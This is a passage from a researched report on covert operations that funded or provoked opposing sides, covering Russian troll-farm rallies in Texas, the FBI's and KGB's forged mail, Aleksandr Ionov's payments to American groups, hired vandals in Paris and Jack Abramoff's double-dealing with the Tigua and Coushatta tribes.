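The protesters probably didn't need much persuading either. Some came because they recognised the names of others who had said they would attend, including a member of the Aryan Renaissance Society, a neo-Nazi group. Similar protests had already happened elsewhere in Texas. The Christian Science Monitor's *Are open carry protesters fueling fear outside a Texas mosque?* describes about a dozen armed activists outside a mosque in Irving, near Dallas, in November 2015. One of their signs read "Stop the Islamization of America", nearly the same slogan that Heart of Texas used six months later. The same group, the Bureau on American Islamic Relations, faced an armed counter-protest in South Dallas in April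 2016, according to TheBlaze's *Things Get Tense in Dallas as Armed Group's Anti-Mosque Rally Is Met* (2016).

In August 2016, three months after the Houston rallies, a "White Lives Matter" group protested outside the Houston offices of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. In *White Supremacist Group Behind Houston “White Lives Matter” Protest*, Mayo (2016) identified the organisers as local leaders of the Aryan Renaissance Society and reported a turnout of about a dozen. Snopes (2016) reported about twenty and named the spokesman as Ken Reed, presumably the same man who had stood outside the Islamic center in May. Houston's white supremacists could evidently gather a crowd of that size without outside help.

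The agency probably determined when and where the May confrontation happened. Reporters at the time named only Heart of Texas as the organiser of the protest, and without that protest the activists would have had nothing to oppose that day. It's much less clear that the agency brought anyone new into either movement.

Some participants doubted that the Russian role mattered. One interviewee learned of it from a photograph of the rally on the front page of The New York Times, laughed, and decided that opposing hateful people was worthwhile whoever had called the event. Activists in Washington, DC, were more upset in 2018, when Facebook removed an event page for a counter-protest against white nationalists because one of the agency's operatives had been working on it with them. They had been organising the protest themselves, and one of them, Andrew Batcher, complained that the removal made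 them look like "Russian pawns".

### New York after the election

The New York rallies look similar to the Houston ones, though there is less evidence for them. Prosecutors allege that on 12 November 2016, four days after Donald Trump's election, one of the agency's groups held a rally to "show your support for President-Elect Donald Trump" and another held one called "Trump is NOT my President". A week later the agency organised "Charlotte Against Trump" in North Carolina.

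The indictment does not specify how many people attended these rallies, whether the two New York crowds met, or whether the agency paid anyone to take part. Fox News noted that the November rallies are the only anti-Trump events in the indictment, and that prosecutors did not connect them to the widespread protests against Trump at the time. Photographs from that day show people in Manhattan with "not my president" signs, but many of them could have been there without seeing any of the agency's posts. The Senate committee later described the New York rallies as fact but cited only the indictment, so they remain an allegation.

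Even a rally with a pro-Clinton title could be hostile to her. In July 2016, according to prosecutors, the agency's United Muslims of America page promoted a rally in Washington, DC, called "Support Hillary. Save American Muslims". The agency recruited an American to hold up a picture of Clinton with a quotation attributed to her that praised Sharia law as "a powerful new direction of freedom". Within three weeks, the agency was using the same page to tell Muslim voters that they were "between Hillary Clinton and a hard place". Clinton's campaign could not have used this kind of support, so the event was closer to a false-flag account than to two-sided funding.

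### Errands and payments

The agency's staff couldn't attend their own rallies, so they asked Americans to help. Prosecutors allege that by late August 2016 the agency had a list of more than 100 people, with their contact details, political views and the tasks it had asked them to do.

Some of the tasks were ordinary campaign work. "Matt Skiber", an American persona the agency invented, offered a recruiter for a "March for Trump" rally in New York money for posters and a megaphone. The agency also wired money to a grassroots group in Florida for rally materials. Others were stranger. Davies (2018) reported that someone was to play Clinton at a Florida rally, wearing a prison uniform and standing in a cage on a flatbed truck. The agency paid one person to build the cage and another to wear the costume, then sent the impersonator money to travel from New York and do it again. Three days before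 Prigozhin's 55th birthday, an American stood outside the White House with a sign wishing "Dear Boss" a happy birthday, which the agency had explained was for "our funder".

Prosecutors did not allege that any American knew who was behind the requests, according to the ABA Journal's *Special counsel indicts 13 Russian nationals over 2016 election interference*. They say the agency moved the money through bank and PayPal accounts it had opened with other Americans' stolen identities.

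The agency also paid people with very different politics. Through a page called BlackFist, it gave a black activist about $700 to teach 12 self-defence classes in a local park. Another page, Black4Black, offered black-led businesses in Cleveland free promotion in return for personal information. The agency also made a little money from its audiences on both sides. Prosecutors say it typically charged American merchants and websites $25 to $50 for a promotional post on pages such as Being Patriotic and Blacktivist.

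Self-defence classes and Trump rallies aren't opposing campaigns, though. The sides in Houston did oppose each other, but the known spending there went to advertisements, not to the activists.

### Both sides of an online argument

Rallies were a small part of the agency's work, which was mostly online. Researchers have found the agency's accounts on both sides of several disputes.

Arif, Stewart and Starbird (2018), in *Acting the Part*, mapped who retweeted whom in Twitter conversations about Black Lives Matter and police shootings in 2016. The users split into two communities, one broadly supportive of the movement and one broadly hostile to it. Both included accounts that Twitter had suspended for belonging to the agency. The researchers read those accounts' posts and profiles closely and concluded that the operators were playing characters to suit each audience, some of them close to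 caricatures. The agency was therefore present on both sides, though the study doesn't show that it put equal effort into them.

In *Weaponized Health Communication*, Broniatowski, Jamison, Qi and colleagues (2018) compared known bots and Russian trolls with average users, using almost 1.8 million tweets from July 2014 to September 2017. The trolls were more likely than average users to tweet about vaccination. The researchers also analysed 253 tweets with the hashtag #VaccinateUS, which they linked to Russian troll accounts. They classed 43% as favouring vaccination, 38% as opposing it and 19% as neutral, so the tweets were nearly even between the two sides. But 253 is a tiny number beside the 10.4 million tweets that the Senate committee attributed to the agency, and vaccines were never one of its main subjects.

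The timing of the posts is further evidence that a single employer ran the opposing accounts. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, described the agency tweeting from its left-wing accounts one hour and its right-wing accounts the next, moving staff around as events required. In September 2017, Senator James Lankford told a hearing that Russian trolls were promoting both #TakeAKnee and #BoycottNFL during the dispute over football players kneeling for the national anthem. He attributed this to Russian "troll farms" in general, so his statement is weaker evidence about this company.

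### A preferred candidate

The Senate committee found that the agency's activity before the presidential vote was "almost invariably supportive" of Trump. Its right-wing accounts backed him, while its left-wing accounts attacked Clinton and promoted her Democratic rival Bernie Sanders or the Green candidate Jill Stein. Some told black voters not to vote. Prosecutors quote an internal instruction for staff to criticise Clinton and every other candidate except Sanders and Trump. Renée DiResta, who led one of the research teams advising the committee, reported finding no pro-Clinton content.

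So in the election, the agency's left-wing and right-wing accounts worked towards the same result, much as an AI super PAC network does when it backs friendly candidates in both parties. Young Mie Kim, who studies digital advertising at the University of Wisconsin, found that the agency used Facebook ads to try to keep likely Clinton voters from voting for her. She found no comparable effort aimed at the right.

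Only 7% of the agency's Facebook posts and 6% of its tweets named Trump or Clinton. The committee warned that these figures did not mean the election was a minor concern, because the agency used harmless posts to win an audience for the few that mattered.

The agency also targeted some groups of Americans more than others. For New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency*, DiResta's team used data that the social media companies gave the committee. They found that the agency had aimed dozens of pages and accounts at black Americans, compared with one or two for other ethnic and religious groups.

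In disputes like the one in Houston, the agency seems to have wanted both sides to fight. John Kelly, head of the social media analysis firm Graphika, compared the rallies to "arming two sides in a civil war" so that they fight each other first. The agency also showed no interest in what happened to the library, as one would expect if it only wanted a fight. It apparently saw no contradiction in encouraging such fights while backing one candidate for president.

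After the election, the agency's Instagram activity rose by 238% and its Facebook activity by 59%, and its left-wing accounts took up hashtags such as #Resist and #Impeach45. The committee concluded that the agency had shifted towards stirring up anti-Trump feeling on the left. Jamie Fly of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that tracks Russian propaganda, told Kruzel that the output after the election still mostly supported the Trump administration. The two views are compatible, since Fly was describing Russian propaganda more broadly, and the agency could have shifted towards anti-Trump material without it becoming the majority. Before the vote, bringing angry left-wing voters to the polls could have hurt Trump, which may be why the first anti-Trump rally in the indictment took place on 12 November, four days after the election.

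## Secret services that paid or provoked real groups on opposing sides

The Internet Research Agency had to invent the Texans it used, but secret services have more often worked through real people, by paying or tricking them. The tsarist police and, a century later, a Russian agent named Aleksandr Ionov gave money to real organisations. The FBI and the KGB mostly relied on forged mail. Since 2023, hired vandals in France have attacked Jewish and Muslim sites, leaving each community to guess who was responsible.

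These cases are useful mainly because internal messages from several of them show what the services wanted and what they thought they had achieved, which outsiders rarely get to see. None is a clean case of one principal secretly funding two opposing campaigns.

### Unions under police protection

At the end of the 19th century, Russian workers could not legally strike or form unions, so revolutionaries were often the only people offering to help them. Sergei Zubatov, who ran the Moscow office of the tsar's secret police, the Okhrana, thought the state could compete with them for workers' support. He had moved in revolutionary circles as a schoolboy before he became an informant. He believed that most workers wanted better pay and shorter hours and had little interest in revolution. In 1901 he began setting up legal unions under police supervision, a policy known as "police socialism".

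The police gave the organisers money, places to meet and protection from arrest, which was probably the most valuable of the three. In Minsk, Zubatov persuaded Jewish activists to found the Independent Jewish Workers Party as a rival to the Bund, a clandestine Jewish socialist party. The new party told Jewish workers that they would do well under the tsar if they stayed out of political protests.

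The Russian state was now on both sides of labour disputes, because its laws banned strikes while its police encouraged workers to make demands. Members believed the tsar would back them against the factory owners. The owners had assumed he was on their side, and they complained when the police helped strikers. This was controlled opposition more than two-sided funding, and it wasn't very secret, since people nicknamed the Minsk party's followers after Zubatov.

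Zubatov's plan seemed to work at first. In February 1902, about 50,000 Moscow workers marched peacefully to a monument to Alexander II, the tsar who had freed the serfs. But a union that never wins anything loses its members, so Zubatov's organisers had to call strikes to get results. In July 1903, a strike they had helped to start in Odessa became part of a general strike across southern Russia. The Minsk party had dissolved itself the month before, and the government dismissed Zubatov that August.

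Georgy Gapon, a priest who had worked with Zubatov, later ran a workers' assembly in St Petersburg with police approval and some police money. In January 1905 he led a huge crowd towards the Winter Palace with a petition for the tsar. Soldiers opened fire and killed at least 130 people, which set off the revolution that the police unions were supposed to prevent. The workers had joined with grievances of their own, and they would still have known how to organise if the police had stopped paying for the meetings.

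### The FBI's cartoons

The FBI set two black nationalist groups in California against each other without founding or funding any group. In August 1967, it extended COINTELPRO, its programme of covert action against American political groups, to what it called "Black Nationalist Hate Groups". The stated goals included preventing violence and stopping militant groups from forming a coalition.

Much of what is known about the FBI's covert action against black nationalists comes from the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976. Its staff report, *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, quotes the Bureau's memos at length. The FBI authorised nearly 300 actions against black nationalists and aimed 233 of them at the Panthers, a Marxist party founded in Oakland.

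The Panthers' rival in southern California was the US Organization ("us", not "United States"), led by Ron Karenga. The two groups were already enemies in November 1968, when the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told 14 field offices that a state of "gang warfare" existed between them and asked for ways to exploit it. On 17 January 1969, US members killed two Panthers, Bunchy Carter and John Huggins, on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles. A month later, the FBI's San Diego office asked for permission to send out cartoons.

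The cartoons mocked the Panthers as useless and corrupt, and the FBI made it look as if the US Organization had drawn them. The San Diego office mailed the first cartoon to five Panthers and two underground newspapers in early March, and soon reported that the Panthers blamed US for it.

Then the two groups in San Diego began to make peace. The local Panther leader said that his members would not hold a grudge over the Los Angeles killings, and on 2 April the two groups met without showing any weapons and tried to talk out their differences. The San Diego office had asked for three more cartoons the day it learned of the leader's promise, and it posted them shortly after hearing about the talks. On 4 April, Panthers chased US members out of a park, and US members broke into a Panther political class and roughed up a woman, clashes that the agent in charge credited to the cartoons.

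US members killed two more San Diego-area Panthers that year, John Savage in May and Sylvester Bell in August, and someone bombed the US office. The FBI's San Diego office responded to Bell's death by considering another cartoon. It also wrote to Karenga in the name of a US member, hinting that he should retaliate for an article in the Panthers' newspaper. By May 1970, the Los Angeles office had reported that the local Panthers were too afraid of US to attack it. It planned to tell US where and when the Panthers would meet, to "grant nature the opportunity to take her due course".

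Headquarters did turn some ideas down. It rejected a plan to send David Hilliard, the Panthers' chief of staff, a letter from an imaginary hitman, because the threat might count as extortion and embarrass the Bureau.

James Adams, an FBI official, testified that the Bureau had not contemplated violence in any of its programmes. The committee's staff found it beyond doubt that senior officials had wanted violent confrontations, but they couldn't link any particular letter or cartoon to any particular killing. Carter and Huggins died before the first cartoon went out, so the feud could turn deadly without the FBI. But the truce in San Diego suggests that the feud might have ended sooner if the Bureau had not interfered.

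In Chicago, the Bureau sent warnings to both sides. In December 1968, the Panthers were discussing an alliance with the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed street gang. In January 1969, FBI headquarters approved an anonymous letter telling the gang's leader, Jeff Fort, that the Panthers had a "hit out" for him. The Chicago office decided against a matching letter to the Panthers because it didn't think they were violent enough for the letter to work. But in April, headquarters approved a letter warning the Panther leader Fred Hampton that someone wanted him out of the way and that Fort was interested. The committee's staff found no evidence that the letter to Fort caused any later clash.

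There is better evidence that forged mail worked inside the Panthers' own party. In March 1970 the FBI sent an anonymous letter to Eldridge Cleaver, a Panther leader living in Algeria, claiming that leaders in California were undermining him. Cleaver assumed the party's representative in Scandinavia had written it and expelled three of the party's international representatives. When the leaders compared this letter with a later one, some suspected the CIA or the FBI, but they soon came to suspect Panthers in Europe instead.

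The programme came to light because activists stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent them to the press. Carl Stern, a reporter for NBC, read some of the files and asked the FBI for the documents that had authorised the programme. After a two-year legal battle, the Bureau released the first of them in December 1973, more than four years after the San Diego cartoons.

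### What the KGB sent to black organisations

The KGB, the Soviet security service, tried something very similar in New York. The main source is *The Sword and the Shield* (1999), by the historian Christopher Andrew and the former KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin. In their account, the KGB forged racist pamphlets in 1971 in the name of the Jewish Defense League, a militant group led by Meir Kahane, and posted them to black militant groups. It also wrote to about 60 black organisations, inventing attacks by the League on black people and calling for revenge. The same year, KGB headquarters told its New York officers to plant a bomb in a black neighbourhood and then phone black organisations to blame the League. There is no sign that anyone carried out the bombing.

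The League and the black militant groups were real, and there was already tension between black and Jewish New Yorkers, so the KGB only had to exaggerate it. It also had to deceive only one side. All of this mail went to black organisations, and the League would have learned of the quarrel when someone sought revenge.

These stories are documented but unproven. Mitrokhin copied KGB files by hand between 1972 and 1984 and brought his notes to Britain in 1992. The original files are in Russia, where outside historians can't check his wording or see what he left out. The files were also biased, because KGB officers wrote them for superiors who wanted to hear about successes. The notes are fairly good evidence that the KGB planned an operation, but poor evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

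Before the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles, the KGB posted leaflets in the name of the Ku Klux Klan that threatened African and Asian athletes. The evidence for this forgery doesn't depend on Mitrokhin, who was still in Russia when the Americans exposed it. The State Department recorded the episode in its reports on Soviet operations, according to *The Other St. Petersburg* (2026), a commentary by the Polish law firm Kancelaria Prawna Skarbiec.

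### Aleksandr Ionov's American allies

Ionov, who runs the Anti-Globalization Movement of Russia, went back to paying people. His group has brought separatists and radicals from many countries to conferences in Moscow. The Moscow Times reported that the planned guest list for one in 2015 included Texas nationalists, Sinn Féin and the Uhuru Movement, a black socialist group in the US. A politician from Rodina, a Russian nationalist party, told one of the conferences that the aim was to embrace "everyone both right and left" who supported Russia, according to Euromaidan Press' *Separatists of the world again meet in Moscow to support Russia and oppose US*.

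Ionov was also an asset of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. William Pryor, the chief judge of a federal appeals court, sets out the evidence in *United States of America versus Augustus C. Romain, Jr* (2026), a case about the African People's Socialist Party, which leads the Uhuru Movement, and Black Hammer, which Augustus Romain founded after leaving the Party in 2018. The U.S. Justice Department's *Russian National Charged With Conspiring* (2022) reports prosecutors' further claims about an unnamed Californian secession group. Two secessionist leaders, Louis Marinelli of California and Daniel Miller of the Texas Nationalist Movement, have acknowledged receiving Russian help, in interviews with Snopes (2017) and KQED respectively.

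| Recipient | Support | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| African People's Socialist Party | Trips to Moscow, a $500 donation, and $7,000 of a promised $12,000 for a protest tour | Established in court |
| Black Hammer | Flights and hotels for a 2022 protest against Meta, Facebook's parent company | Established in court |
| Unnamed Californian secession group | Part of the cost of a 2018 rally in Sacramento | Alleged by prosecutors |
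| Marinelli's secession campaign | Free office space in Moscow for a Californian "embassy" | Established by Marinelli's admission |
| Texas Nationalist Movement | A "small grant" towards attending a Moscow conference, amount undisclosed | Established by Miller's admission |

There is no evidence that Ionov paid the Black socialists and Texas nationalists to campaign against each other, though they would disagree about most things. All of these groups were hostile to the US government or wanted to secede from the country. Prosecutors also allege in the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Russian Intelligence Officers Charged* (2023) that he asked several groups for statements supporting the same Russian-backed breakaway region of Ukraine. By the test applied to the AI super PACs, Ionov was backing one side and finding very different people to support it.

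The Party knew who Ionov was, though the American public and the US government did not. Its chairman, Omali Yeshitela, returned from Moscow in 2015 and told members that Ionov's organisation was clearly an instrument of the Russian government, adding, "This does not disturb us." Prosecutors alleged that the Party's leaders discussed by email whether Russia was using the organisation to divide Americans, and thought it "more than likely".

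In July 2015 Ionov told Penny Hess, another of the Party's leaders, to draft a petition to the United Nations accusing the US of genocide against African people. He explained that his own organisation could only sign as a supporter because its members weren't black. Kancelaria Prawna Skarbiec points out that the Civil Rights Congress, an American group close to the Communist Party, had delivered a very similar petition in 1951. After the protest tour, Ionov's colleagues wanted links and attendance figures. Yeshitela blamed the missing $5,000 on Ionov's need to justify the spending to whoever supplied it.

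Ionov had his own reasons to make the results look good. The Denver Gazette reported that, according to prosecutors, his FSB contact was at first disappointed that the Sacramento rally hadn't caused more discord. The next month, Ionov sent the contact press coverage of the secession movement, reminded him that he had asked for "turmoil", and wrote, "there you go." That coverage isn't evidence that the payment made the movement any bigger.

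Yeshitela founded the Party in 1972, and its views on colonialism were decades older than its relationship with Ionov. The movement responded to the charges by saying that the black community had run the campaigns in its own interests and that it was insulting to suggest otherwise (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022). In court, the defendants argued that they were Russia's allies, not its agents. Pryor answered that shared beliefs gave them a motive to accept Ionov's direction. Both accounts can be true. The money seems to have affected which events the Party held and when, but there's little reason to think it changed what anyone believed.

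Ionov may not have cared much about the Party's own goals. The defence cited a message in which he apparently told his FSB contact that the Russians were "ruining" the Party. The appeals court said this made no difference to the charge, which was acting for Russia without notifying the attorney general.

Prosecutors charged Ionov in July 2022. On the same day, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Targets the Kremlin's Continued Malign Political Influence Operations* (2022) announced sanctions against him for supporting groups that he and Russian intelligence expected to cause "socio-political disturbances". In April 2023 a grand jury also charged four Americans and two FSB officers. In September 2024 a jury in Tampa acquitted Yeshitela, Hess and Jesse Nevel of acting as unregistered agents of Russia, but convicted them and Romain of conspiring to do so. The judge sentenced the three Party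 members to 36 months of probation and Romain to 60 months. The three members' probation has since ended early, as the Party's newspaper, The Burning Spear, announced in *Uhuru 3 win early termination of probation in victory for anti-colonial free speech*.

The appeals court upheld all four convictions on 5 August 2026. Two weeks earlier, defense lawyer Leonard Goodman had said that if the defendants lost, they would ask for a rehearing and then go to the Supreme Court, according to The Burning Spear's *Fed court to decide landmark First Amendment case* (2026). Ionov and the two FSB officers are still at large.

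### Hired vandals in France

In autumn 2023, soon after Hamas's attack on Israel, stencilled blue Stars of David appeared on buildings around Paris, and many people took them for antisemitic threats. Whoever planned this provocation didn't need a political group. Police arrested a Moldovan couple, and investigators identified a pro-Russian Moldovan businessman as the alleged instigator. According to KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies at King's College London, a leaked memo showed that French intelligence suspected Russia's FSB.

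In the best-documented case, in the early hours of 14 May 2024, two Bulgarians put red handprints on the wall at the Holocaust memorial in Paris that honours people who protected Jews during the Second World War. A security guard chased them off after a few minutes, and a third man filmed the stencils before running away. Le Rubicon reports that the images went viral within hours, through local officials, French news media and a network of fake accounts tied to a Russian disinformation operation. The argument about them went on for weeks. Officials and journalists who condemned the vandalism also spread the images, in good faith and at no cost to whoever had ordered it.

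Red hands recall a photograph of one of the killers of two Israeli soldiers in Ramallah in 2000, so Jewish viewers could easily read them as a threat from supporters of the Palestinians. Those supporters could then be blamed for something they hadn't done.

The men who did it denied any such purpose. Before the trial, they said they had acted for "peace", as Suc reported in *First trial begins over alleged Russian dirty tricks campaign in France*. In court they said they had done it for money, according to Euronews (2025). The court convicted four Bulgarians in October 2025 and found that the vandalism was part of a coordinated operation to exploit existing divisions. Newsday reported sentences of two to four years. French intelligence attributed the operation to Russia, and so did the men's defence lawyer, according to Kyiv Post's *Four Bulgarian Nationals Jailed for Defacing Paris WW2 Memorial*.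 The lawyer had an obvious reason to agree, because it made the men look like pawns.

In September 2025, someone left pigs' heads outside nine mosques in and around Paris, several with President Macron's name written on them. Later that month, Serbia's interior ministry announced the arrest of 11 people over the incident. It accused the same group of throwing green paint at the Holocaust memorial, synagogues and a Jewish restaurant in Paris, and of acting on the instructions of a foreign intelligence service. If the ministry was right, one team had attacked both Jews and Muslims within a few months, and neither community had to do anything except react. This claim is weaker than the finding in the red hands case, because an arrest shows only whom the police suspect.

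## Lobbyists and companies that worked both sides

The motive in American lobbying has usually been money, whereas secret services set groups against each other to cause trouble. One pair of lobbyists charged clients on opposite sides of the same fight, and several companies have secretly paid groups to attack a rival or defeat a bill.

### Closing the Tigua casino

The Tigua opened the Speaking Rock Casino near El Paso in 1993. It was a $60-million-a-year business, according to the Washington Post editorial *Tale of tribal trickery*. Texas sued in 1999, arguing that a 1987 federal law on the tribe's status barred the Tigua from offering any gambling that Texas prohibited.

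The Senate Indian Affairs Committee found no evidence that Jack Abramoff or Michael Scanlon influenced the decision to sue. The two men took an interest in the lawsuit in 2001, when they were working for the Louisiana Coushatta, a tribe with a casino in southwest Louisiana.

The Tigua casino in El Paso, at the far end of Texas from Louisiana, hardly competed with the Louisiana Coushatta's casino for gamblers. But most of the Coushatta casino's customers were Texans, especially from around Houston, and another tribe, the Alabama-Coushatta, planned a casino in east Texas. Abramoff and Scanlon told the Louisiana Coushatta that if the Tigua won, Texas would have to let the Alabama-Coushatta open one too. They also said that Texas was one vote away from legalising casinos. William Worfel, a former vice-chairman of the tribe, told the committee he later learned that the claim about the vote was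 far from true. The casino was the tribe's only business, worth about $300 million a year, and the council followed the advice.

Abramoff proposed that his old friend Ralph Reed fight gambling in public. Reed was the former executive director of the Christian Coalition, a conservative evangelical group. A casino owner and an evangelical campaigner could not be seen together. Worfel said, "It can't get out. He's Christian Coalition."

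So the tribe paid Reed's firm through intermediaries. In March 2001, it sent $400,000 for a campaign against new gambling in Louisiana. The money went through an apparently dormant insurance company to the American International Center, which began paying Reed's firm the same day. The center's website later called it "a premiere international think tank". Scanlon controlled it, its address was a beach house in Delaware, and its two directors were a yoga instructor and a former lifeguard, David Grosh. Grosh told the committee's staff that if the center was a think tank, he didn't know what it studied.

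Reed accepted $4.2 million from Abramoff and Scanlon for the campaign in Texas, according to *Ralph Reed played tribes against each other*, which summarises reporting by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The committee found that the Louisiana Coushatta largely funded the effort against the Tigua.

In November 2001, Reed reported that he had recruited more than 50 pastors, whose churches had over 40,000 members in total, to give "moral support" to John Cornyn, the state's attorney general, who was pursuing the case. When the Tigua placed newspaper advertisements asking Texans to plead with Cornyn, Reed suggested a phone bank that would call sympathisers and connect them to the offices of Cornyn and the governor. Reed was reporting to the man who was paying him, so he may have exaggerated his work. The Washington Post quotes an email Abramoff sent Reed that month: "We should continue to pile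 on until the place is shuttered."

The casino closed on 12 February 2002 under a federal court order. The courts had ruled on the wording of the 1987 law, so the pastors probably had little influence on the judges. The pastors or the people paying them may have had more effect on the Texas legislature, where the lieutenant governor had refused to schedule a vote on a bill that would have helped the tribe. Abramoff later took credit for that refusal.

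### Selling the Tigua a rescue

By then Abramoff was seeking the Tigua's business. On 5 February, Reed passed on a tip that a judge was about to order the closure, and Abramoff forwarded it to Scanlon with the comment "Close the f'ing thing already!!" The next day Abramoff phoned Marc Schwartz, who handled the tribe's public relations, said he was indignant at the injustice the tribe had suffered, and offered to help for free.

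On 9 February, a newspaper reported that the Tigua would ask the Supreme Court to keep the casino open. Scanlon wrote, "Uh oh?" If the Court had agreed, the Louisiana Coushatta would have been upset and the Tigua would not have needed rescuing.

Abramoff and Scanlon met the tribal council on the day the casino closed. A week later, the El Paso Times reported on its front page that 450 employees had received their final notices, and Abramoff wrote to Scanlon, "Is life great or what!!!"

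Their plan, Operation Open Doors, was for a friendly congressman to slip a clause into an unrelated bill allowing the casino to reopen. The Washington Post quotes Abramoff telling the tribe's representative that he already had "a couple of Senators willing to ram this through". His firm, Greenberg Traurig, would charge nothing until the casino reopened, and about $150,000 a month after that. Scanlon would run a national campaign to stop opponents from removing the clause, and he asked for $5.4 million in advance. The tribe bargained him down to $4.2 million and paid it in three instalments in March 2002.

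About $1.85 million of that went secretly to Abramoff. The committee said this was half of Scanlon's profit, which implies he spent only about $500,000 on the work. The Tigua also made about $300,000 in political donations at Abramoff's direction. One of Abramoff's colleagues planned to use those donations to win federal money for other clients.

Abramoff said that Bob Ney, a Republican congressman from Ohio, had agreed to put the clause in an election reform bill. The plan also needed Senator Christopher Dodd, whose support Scanlon claimed to have arranged but had not. Ney raised the subject with Dodd in July, and Abramoff told Scanlon in an urgent email that Dodd had looked at Ney like a "deer in headlights". The next day Abramoff updated the Tigua on the bill, but the update was about a different disagreement between the parties. The bill passed in October without the clause. Dodd's staff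 told the committee they had never seen a draft that included it.

That summer Abramoff had also asked the Tigua for $50,000 toward a golf trip to Scotland for Ney and others. Schwartz got the money from the Alabama-Coushatta instead, because the clause was supposed to help them too. Reed, who had campaigned against both tribes' casinos, went on the trip.

| When | Who paid | Who received it | Amount | Purpose |
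|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Abramoff and Scanlon, largely with the Louisiana Coushatta's money | Reed | $4.2 million | Closing the Tigua and Alabama-Coushatta casinos |
| March 2002 | The Tigua | Scanlon's firm | $4.2 million | Reopening the Tigua casino |
| From March 2002 | Scanlon | Abramoff | About $1.85 million | Abramoff's hidden share of the Tigua's fee |
| 2002 | The Tigua | Politicians and committees that Abramoff chose | About $300,000 | Winning support for the clause |
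| 2002 | The Alabama-Coushatta | Abramoff's charity | $50,000 | The golf trip |

The two sums of $4.2 million are separate, and the match seems to be a coincidence.

### What each party knew

The Louisiana Coushatta knew they were secretly paying Reed through intermediaries meant to hide the source of the money, but they didn't know that Abramoff was taking half of Scanlon's profits or that the two men had gone on to work for the Tigua.

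The Tigua checked Abramoff's credentials by reading press coverage of him and looking into his firm. He told them he represented the Louisiana Coushatta but said that tribe had no problem with them. He also admitted to being a friend of Reed's. According to the Tigua's lawyer, he presented the friendship as an advantage because Reed kept him informed about the anti-gambling campaign. The Tigua could easily have concluded that Abramoff was spying on Reed for them, when he had actually hired Reed to campaign against them. Carlos Hisa, the tribe's lieutenant governor, later told the Senate that they had "no warning."

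Abramoff insisted that nobody could know he was working for the Tigua, because the clause had to get through Congress unnoticed. He never registered as their lobbyist, and Hisa said that Abramoff worked for free partly to avoid the disclosure forms. Secrecy made some sense as a legislative tactic, but it also kept the Louisiana Coushatta from finding out about his work for the Tigua.

Reed said he didn't know the money came from the Louisiana Coushatta, but his emails show he knew a client wanted the casinos closed. In December 2001, Abramoff warned him that they would lose "this client" if the Alabama-Coushatta's casino stayed open, and Reed replied that the client wouldn't find anyone better. Neither named the client in that exchange.

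But Reed had worked for a casino-owning tribe before. In 1999 the Mississippi Choctaw paid him more than $1 million, through Abramoff's previous firm, to campaign against rival gambling in Alabama. One of Abramoff's emails to him about payment was titled "Disbursement on behalf of Choctaw Indians". Nell Rogers, the tribe's planner, told the committee she understood that Reed did not want a tribe with gambling interests to pay him directly. Reed has acknowledged that a gambling tribe supplied $1.15 million that went to two anti-gambling groups in Alabama, though he says none of it was casino revenue. The groups say they would have refused the money if they had known its source.

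None of this disproves Reed's denial about Texas. It does make it hard to believe that he had no suspicions.

Scanlon pleaded guilty to federal charges in November 2005 and Abramoff in January 2006. Abramoff admitted in his plea agreement that Scanlon's profit margin on the tribal contracts was about 80%. The Tigua's money was a small part of the total. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight Abramoff Tribal Lobbying Scandal* (2022) reports that six tribes paid Scanlon's companies at least $66 million over three years, of which Abramoff received about $21 million. The other tribes complained mainly that the pair had grossly overcharged them.

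### Who was the principal?

The two tribes were separate principals, each knowingly funding one side, so the affair isn't two-sided funding. Abramoff and Scanlon could arguably be called the principals instead, because they exaggerated the threat from Texas, chose the tactics and kept much of the money. The campaign to reopen the casino seems to have existed mainly so that they could charge for it. But they supplied none of the money, and the Louisiana Coushatta had their own reason to fund their side, since they wanted to keep competitors away from their Texan customers.

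The two men seem to have realized late that the tribe they were ruining might also become a client. The first approach to the Tigua that the committee describes came in February 2002, when the tribe had almost lost in court. This timing suggests that they had not planned to make the Tigua desperate enough to hire them. The case would be different if they had spent their own profits on closing the casino for that purpose.

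Full disclosure of donors would have shown only two unrelated tribes, each paying for the cause it believed in. Only a list of Scanlon's clients would have revealed the link between them. Similarly, it would take a client list to expose a marketing agency that quietly worked for both of the rival AI super PAC networks. The committee therefore advised tribes to add conflict-of-interest protections to their contracting rules.

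### Borrowing an opponent's voice

A casino owner that pays evangelical pastors gains credibility from people who would normally oppose it. Abramoff had already used this tactic for eLottery, a company that sold lottery tickets online. In 2000, Congress considered a bill to ban internet gambling, but it failed. According to Rampton's *How a Lobbyist Stacked the Deck*, a summary of a Washington Post investigation, eLottery paid Christian and conservative groups to oppose the bill on the grounds that it would promote gambling. Reed and the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist were both involved. Rampton adds that when Jeb Bush, then governor of Florida, refused to sign a public letter against the bill, a freelance lobbyist forged his signature and sent the letter anyway.

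eLottery, a gambling company, funded only one side, even though it paid opponents of gambling. All the money went towards defeating one bill. To fund both sides, the company would also have had to pay for a campaign in favour of the bill's proposed ban.

A company's opponents can argue its case more persuasively than its allies. A congressman can ignore a gambling company's attack on a gambling ban, but if anti-gambling campaigners attack it, he may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the bill. Some of the campaigners eLottery paid may have sincerely thought so, but he would still have wanted to know who was paying them.

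This method depends on secrecy even more than ordinary astroturfing does. A residents' group found to have corporate money may keep some of its credibility because its members still live in the area, but an anti-gambling group found to be funded by a gambling company loses its credibility as an opponent of gambling, which was all the company was paying for.

Real opponents also cost money, and Scanlon and Abramoff later replaced Reed, at least in some campaigns, with groups that did not exist. One of Scanlon's employees kept a box of mobile phones, each with a group's name taped to the back, and answered each phone with that name. Talking points for one of the groups, Concerned Citizens Against Gaming Expansion, included the claim that it was "by no means bogus". Rogers told the committee that she had believed two of these groups, which the Choctaw were paying for, were real organisations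 working on the tribe's behalf.

### Companies behind their rivals' critics

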